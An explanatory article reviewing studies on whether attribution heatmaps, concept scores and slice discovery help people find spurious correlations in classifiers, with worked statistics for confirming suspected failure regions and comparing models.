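Participants firmly rejected the models with wrong training labels, reset weights or unfamiliar inputs, but mainly because they could see that the predicted breeds were wrong. They were less sure about the model with the spurious background. Most said its attributions didn't highlight the part of the image they expected, but some still recommended it.

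This is discouraging because a spurious background is the bug developers most need explanations to catch, since an ordinary accuracy test can miss it. Every participant saw attributions, so we can't tell from the experiment how much the attributions helped. People also know what dogs look like, and Adebayo and colleagues caution that participants might rely less on the predicted labels in an unfamiliar task.

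### Faults that nobody has mentioned

In the 2020 tests, the researchers knew where the fault was and checked whether the heatmaps marked it. A developer usually doesn't know, so *Post hoc explanations may be ineffective for detecting unknown spurious correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) studies what explanations reveal to someone who has not been told about the fault.

The researchers trained models to estimate bone age from hand X-rays, grade arthritis from knee X-rays and recognise dog breeds. They added a signal (a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background) to the training images of one class. To test whether a model relied on the signal, they added it to images the model had placed in other classes. They called the model faulty if more than 85 percent of these images moved to the signal's class, and sound if fewer than 10 percent moved for each signal.

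The next table shows how closely the heatmaps of images with the signal matched its location. Each range covers four attribution methods.

| Images | Tag, faulty model | Tag, sound model | Blur, faulty model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand X-rays | 0.65–0.81 | 0.46–0.61 | 0.13–0.21 |
| Knee X-rays | 0.47–0.76 | 0.41–0.63 | 0.13–0.31 |
| Dog breeds | 0.71–0.88 | 0.73–0.81 | 0.29–0.35 |

The heatmaps mostly missed the blur. They marked the tag in faulty models, but also in sound models that ignored it. For the dogs, the plain gradient matched the tag slightly better in sound models (0.76) than in faulty ones (0.71). A developer therefore can't conclude from a bright patch over a tag that the model relies on the tag.

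A developer who doesn't suspect the tag may look only at untagged images. On untagged hand X-rays, the similarity between the heatmaps of faulty and sound models was 0.35 to 0.39 for three methods and 0.75 for the fourth. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that these heatmaps don't reveal the fault. The lower scores indicate a difference, but nothing in a heatmap of an untagged image suggests a tag, and the heatmaps of two sound models might differ just as much.

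Concept-based explanations had a similar weakness. TCAV, which measures how sensitive a class is to a named concept, revealed the tag and the stripes when the researchers tested for them. Its scores for ordinary clinical concepts, such as the wrist, didn't differ detectably between faulty and sound models. A method that looks for concepts by cutting images into segments isolated the tag in only 25 percent of examples and was ineffective for the stripes and the blur.

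The researchers then asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model, to rate models on the same five-point scale. The researchers told some participants, but not others, about possible spurious signals. The table shows the participants' median ratings.

| Explanation | Not warned: sound model | Not warned: faulty model | Warned: sound model | Warned: faulty model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
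| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad heatmaps | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Most influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Only people who had been warned and saw TCAV scores rejected the faulty model. Without a warning, explanations lowered its median rating from 4 to 3, and the differences were statistically significant. But 3 is the middle of the scale, and people who saw influential training images also gave the sound model a 3.

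These participants at least had a chance to see the signal. In *Towards Benchmarking the Utility of Explanations for Model Debugging*, Idahl, Lyu and colleagues (2021) object that many tests show people only inputs that contain the bug. In their example, they removed every negative sentence containing the word "movie" from a collection of film reviews. A model trained on the rest was only 47.5 percent accurate on test sentences containing "movie", but these made up less than 3.3 percent of the test set.

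When the word appears in 3.3 percent of explanations, someone who reads 20 at random has about an even chance of never seeing it. They would need to read about 90 to have a 95 percent chance of seeing it at least once, and they would still have to notice that the classifier had counted a harmless word as praise.

Explanations can also make people's understanding worse. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) reports a study in which some participants learned about a classifier from images with heatmaps that marked whatever was visually striking, regardless of the classifier. These participants were worse at predicting the classifier's decisions than people who had seen no heatmaps.

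### Information that only a program can read

Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, responded to the 2022 study by replacing the human reader with a classifier. For each of three artefacts (a small square, a stripe and random noise), they trained 100 models that relied on the artefact and 100 that did not. They then trained a classifier to tell faulty models from sound ones, using explanations from 70 models of each kind, and tested it on explanations from the other 30 of each.

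In theory, the lowest possible loss of such a classifier, measured in bits, is

loss = 1 − D(explanations of faulty models, explanations of sound models),

where D is the Jensen–Shannon divergence. D is 0 if the two sets of explanations have the same distribution and 1 if they don't overlap at all. In practice, the classifiers were rarely good enough to estimate D, so the researchers report accuracy, for which guessing scores 50 percent.

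| Images and artefact | Heatmaps | Influential training images | Concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat shapes, square | 80% | 89% | 72% |
| Flat shapes, stripe | 83% | 88% | 71% |
| Flat shapes, noise | 72% | 80% | 74% |
| 3D shapes, square | 100% | 68% | 60% |
| 3D shapes, stripe | 100% | 87% | 72% |
| 3D shapes, noise | 99% | 70% | 57% |

The explanations contain information about the fault, even though people often can't see it. For the 3D shapes, the classifier was at least 98 percent accurate when using heatmaps of images that had no artefact and belonged to classes unconnected with the artefact.

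However, this doesn't answer the question Adebayo and colleagues asked. The classifier was trained on 70 models with the same fault, so the fault was unknown only to a human reader. A developer with one suspicious model has no such collection, and anyone who could build one would already know which fault to look for. A more informative experiment would train the classifier on models that rely on a stripe and test it on models that rely on noise.

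The classifier also doesn't identify the cause. Cardozo and colleagues simulated an ideal heatmap that marks exactly what a model uses. With it, the classifier did no better than guessing on images from unconnected classes that lacked the artefact, because faulty and sound models have identical ideal heatmaps there. With real heatmaps, the classifier scored almost perfectly on such images, so it must have been detecting side effects of training on altered data. These could warn a developer that a model is faulty, but they wouldn't show what to fix.

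### Putting a failure region into words

Slice discovery methods show people a group of misclassified images, and people then describe what the images have in common. Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023), in *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, tested whether these descriptions are correct. Their model detected objects in everyday photographs and had no planted faults. They used Domino and PlaneSpot, which both cluster embeddings while taking errors into account.

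Each method supplied 20 groups, four for each of five kinds of object: aeroplanes, trains, giraffes, skis and broccoli. For comparison, the researchers added 20 groups of randomly chosen errors. Fifteen computer science students each reviewed 12 groups. For each group, a student saw up to 20 images and wrote a hypothesis about where the model performs badly, such as "broccoli on pizza". Three students reviewed each group, which produced 180 hypotheses in total.

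To check a hypothesis, the researchers ranked images of the same object by their CLIP similarity to the description and went through them by hand, keeping up to 40 that matched. They counted the hypothesis as correct if the model's accuracy on these images was at least 20 percentage points below its accuracy on the object in general. They found enough matching images (at least 15) for 136 of the 180 hypotheses.

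| Source of the group | Correct hypotheses | Images that matched the hypothesis, out of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Random errors | 35% | 8.8 |
| PlaneSpot | 49% | 12.8 |
| Domino | 73% | 12.9 |

Domino was clearly better than random errors, but PlaneSpot's advantage was small enough to be due to chance. The 35 percent for random errors is a useful baseline because it shows how often people form a correct hypothesis from an unsorted list of mistakes. Even with Domino, more than a quarter of the hypotheses would have led a developer to the wrong images.

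Hypotheses about groups that looked coherent were no more likely to be correct. The correlation between the number of images that matched a hypothesis and the size of the accuracy gap was 0.08. Of the hypotheses that matched at least 15 of the 20 images, 60 percent were correct, compared with 61 percent of all hypotheses from the two methods.

Because the methods look for errors, they can pick an unrepresentative sample from a group where the model's error rate is no higher than usual. Suppose a model misses broccoli in 30 percent of all photographs and also in 30 percent of those with a white plate, or 60 out of 200. A method could easily pick 20 of those 200 photographs, including 15 where the model missed the broccoli. A student would correctly notice the white plate in every picture but wrongly conclude that white plates cause the model to miss broccoli.

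The students also disagreed about what they saw. All three gave equivalent descriptions for only 25 percent of the groups from Domino and PlaneSpot, and for 30 percent all three descriptions were different. Several descriptions of a group can be right, since an image can belong to more than one failure region, but a developer working alone will probably see only one possibility. Johnson and colleagues suggest that a team could benefit from the disagreement by discussing several hypotheses for each group.

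### Have newer methods changed this?

Newer methods increasingly test their own hypotheses. In *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent*, Li, Lopez Camuñas and colleagues (2025) used an agent called SAIA, built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model. SAIA guesses which attribute a vision model relies on, then generates or edits images to test the guess. Before finishing, it predicts which new images should get high and low scores. If the vision model's scores don't match the predictions, SAIA revises its explanation and starts again, usually stopping after two to four rounds.

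The researchers tested SAIA on 130 models with planted faults, such as a bird detector whose score drops when there is no beach. SAIA's explanations predicted the models' scores better than explanations from agents that didn't check their conclusions. When a model relied strongly on the planted feature, a language model judged SAIA's explanation closer to the truth than a competitor's in about 60 percent of comparisons, where 50 percent would mean no preference.

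Ten further models each relied on two attributes. SAIA found both in 80 percent of cases where the model required both, as with a detector for wooden benches on beaches. It found both in only 20 percent of cases where either was enough, probably because it stopped after confirming one. An agent without the final check never found both. Stronger language models would probably design better experiments today, but they would still miss the second attribute if they stopped after confirming the first.

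SAIA also did worse on unusual faults, such as an apron detector that responds more strongly when men wear the apron. Li and colleagues suspect that the language model's expectations limit the hypotheses it considers. Expectations limit people in much the same way when they haven't been warned about a fault.

Automatic discovery is also spreading to other kinds of data, including audio. *Uncovering shortcut learning in audio classifiers by discovering recurring concepts* (Bolaños, Ferrer and Fuentes, 2026) presents a method that looks for sounds that recur in the explanations for a class. On datasets with planted correlations, the method reliably found shortcuts, such as detecting applause by the presence of laughter. People then review the list of sounds, which is easier than searching for faults without one.

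These results don't overturn the 2022 finding about people, because an agent or an algorithm did the searching. User studies still often tell participants what to look for. *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models through Removal and Retraining* (2025) told participants that the models relied on spurious correlations and gave wolves and snow as an example. The researchers had also added possibly spurious concepts to one model's list. Such a study tests whether people recognise a bad concept when asked to find one, which is closer to the warned condition of the 2022 study.

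### How to confirm a suspected failure

Whoever or whatever proposes a diagnosis, a developer should test it before acting on it:

1. Write the suspicion down as a sentence that could turn out to be false.
2. Collect fresh inputs that match the description. Leave out those that suggested it, and don't let the people who decide what matches see the model's predictions.
3. Compare the error rate on these inputs with the rate on other inputs of the same class.
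4. Change the suspected feature, keep everything else the same, and compare the predictions before and after.

Suppose a developer suspects that a spam filter has trouble with fake parcel notices. A testable sentence would be "The filter misses a larger share of fake parcel notices than of other spam." The developer collects 80 new notices and 400 other spam messages. The filter misses 24 of the notices (30 percent) and 40 of the others (10 percent). The 95 percent confidence interval for the difference between two error rates p₁ and p₂, measured on n₁ and n₂ inputs, is

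(p₁ − p₂) ± 1.96 · √(p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂).

The gap here is 20 ± 10.5 percentage points. The failure region is real, although the gap could be from about 10 to 30 points.

This doesn't explain the failure, but the developer may think that tracking numbers make the notices look legitimate. To test this, the developer deletes the tracking number from all 80 notices and reruns the filter. Suppose it now catches 16 of the 24 it had missed and misses one it had caught. The developer then deletes something else of similar length, such as a postcode, to check whether any deletion would have had the same effect. If that changes only two labels, the tracking number probably caused most of the misses. Adding tracking numbers to other spam should then make the filter miss more of it.

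An attribution can't replace this experiment. Sarpong and Commey point out that most attribution methods measure associations relative to some reference, and that these associations equal the effect of changing a feature only under assumptions that studies rarely state.

If the developer suspects a spurious feature, the fresh inputs should come from another source, because *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations* (2026) notes that test sets often share such features with the training data. Without inputs from another source, the developer has to rely on edits, like removing the source tag from the horse photograph.

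Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) automated most of these steps for text classifiers in *UNMASK*. They tested two older language models, BERT and RoBERTa, on pairs of sentences, where the task was to decide whether the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. People who write such pairs often use a negation to create a contradiction, so a model can learn to predict "contradiction" from words like "never" without comparing the sentences.

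A language model proposed patterns of this kind, each written as a small program that returns true or false for any pair. UNMASK kept ten patterns that were associated with a label in one part of the data and again in another. It then looked at pairs where a pattern was present but its usual label was wrong, to see whether the classifier predicted that label unusually often.

For the final test, GPT-4o rewrote examples to remove the pattern without changing the correct label. The program checked that the pattern was gone, and a different language model checked the meaning. The effect of one edit is

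Δp = p(usual label | edited text) − p(usual label | original text).

A pattern passed if the average Δp was clearly negative and lower than −0.03. BERT relied on nine of the ten patterns and RoBERTa on six. One pattern was very strongly associated with "contradiction" (odds ratio 10), but neither model relied on it. On film reviews, none of the 13 words and phrases that UNMASK could test passed, although they were strongly associated with the labels. Ravuru and Srivastava had expected this, because words of praise are part of what a sentiment classifier should use, and the edits replaced the words but kept the sentiment.

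However, in a check of 100 accepted edits, six failed to preserve the correct label. A good model should change its answer when the correct label changes, so these six alone could lower the average probability by up to 0.06. That is twice the size of the −0.03 threshold, so effects only slightly beyond the threshold are weak evidence. UNMASK also often removes several patterns from a text at once, in which case Δp can overstate the effect of each. It can find only patterns that a short program can recognise, so it would miss an overly formal tone, for example.

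### Why the worst group may be a fluke

Confirmation matters even more when a program has searched many groups, because some will look bad by chance. Suppose a model has a true error rate of 10 percent everywhere, and a developer checks 1,000 groups of 50 inputs. A group is expected to have five errors. The probability that it has at least ten, or 20 percent, is

P = Σ C(50, k) · 0.1ᵏ · 0.9⁵⁰⁻ᵏ, summed from k = 10 to 50, which is 0.0245.

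Here C(50, k) is the number of ways to choose which k inputs are the errors. About 25 of the 1,000 groups will therefore seem to have at least twice the normal error rate, although nothing is wrong with any of them. The worst group will typically have about 13 errors, or 26 percent. A person who looked hard enough could probably find something its members have in common.

*SpurLens* (2025) uses GPT-4 to list objects that often appear with a target, measures how much a model's performance differs between images with and without each object, and selects the object with the largest gap. The largest of many uncertain gaps is likely to be an overestimate, so it needs to be measured again on new images.

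A fresh sample removes most of the flukes. Suppose ten real failure regions, each with a 30 percent error rate, are hidden among the 1,000 ordinary groups. The table shows how many groups of each kind a developer would flag on average, with 50 inputs per group in every sample.

| Rule for flagging a group | Ordinary groups flagged, of 1,000 | Real failure regions flagged, of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| At least 10 errors | 25 | 9.6 |
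| At least 10 errors, and again in a fresh sample | 0.6 | 9.2 |
| At least 16 errors | 0.02 | 4.3 |
| At least 10 errors, then at least 13 in a fresh sample | 0.02 | 7.5 |

After one sample, about 34 groups look suspicious, but most of them are ordinary. Repeating the test on fresh inputs removes nearly all of the ordinary ones and very few real failures.

The last two rules use the Bonferroni correction, which divides the usual 5 percent significance level by the number of tests. With 1,010 groups, a result counts only if the probability of getting it by chance is below about 0.00005, which requires at least 16 errors. This rule misses more than half of the real failures. Screening the groups first and applying the correction to a fresh sample works better, because the developer then corrects for only 34 tests.

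If a few false alarms are acceptable, the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure used in UNMASK is less strict. It sorts the m p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest position i for which

p₍ᵢ₎ ≤ (i/m) · q,

and accepts every result up to that position. If the tests are independent, on average at most a share q of the accepted results will be false.

For example, suppose five suspected regions have p-values of 0.001, 0.012, 0.025, 0.045 and 0.30, and q is 0.05. The limits are 0.01, 0.02, 0.03, 0.04 and 0.05, so the procedure accepts the first three regions. Bonferroni requires a p-value below 0.01, so it accepts only the first.

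Either correction works only if the developer counts every group examined, including those that looked uninteresting. Someone who browses 200 groups and formally tests only the worst one has made 200 comparisons.

### Confirming a difference between two models

The same checks apply to a claim such as "Filter A is better than filter B at catching fake parcel notices." Both filters should classify the same fresh notices, and only the notices they classify differently affect the comparison.

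Suppose the developer tests both filters on 200 new notices. A catches 30 that B misses, and B catches 12 that A misses, so A's catch rate is 9 percentage points higher (18/200). If the filters were equally good, either one would be equally likely to catch each of these 42 notices, and a split at least as uneven as 30 to 12 would occur about 0.8 percent of the time. This is good evidence if the developer tested only this claim, but weak evidence if a program found parcel notices by searching 1,000 groups for the largest difference in the same 200 messages.

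A could also be 9 points better on every kind of spam. The claim would then be true, but the advantage would not be specific to parcel notices. To show that it is, the developer has to compare A's advantage on parcel notices with its advantage on other spam. This takes more data, because the interval for the difference between the two advantages is wider than the interval for either one.

To find the cause, the developer makes the same edit for both models and compares the effects. If deleting the tracking number raises A's average spam score by 0.02 and B's by 0.25, B relies on it more. The developer should calculate a confidence interval for the difference between the effects, here 0.23, rather than test each model separately. Separate tests with a threshold of 0.03 would pass an effect of 0.031 and fail one of 0.029, although the two are practically the same.

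UNMASK used separate tests of this kind to count nine patterns for BERT and six for RoBERTa. For the three patterns that only BERT relied on, RoBERTa's effects were smaller than 0.03 and their confidence intervals included zero in all three training runs, so the two models probably do differ. Comparing their effects directly would also show how large the difference is.
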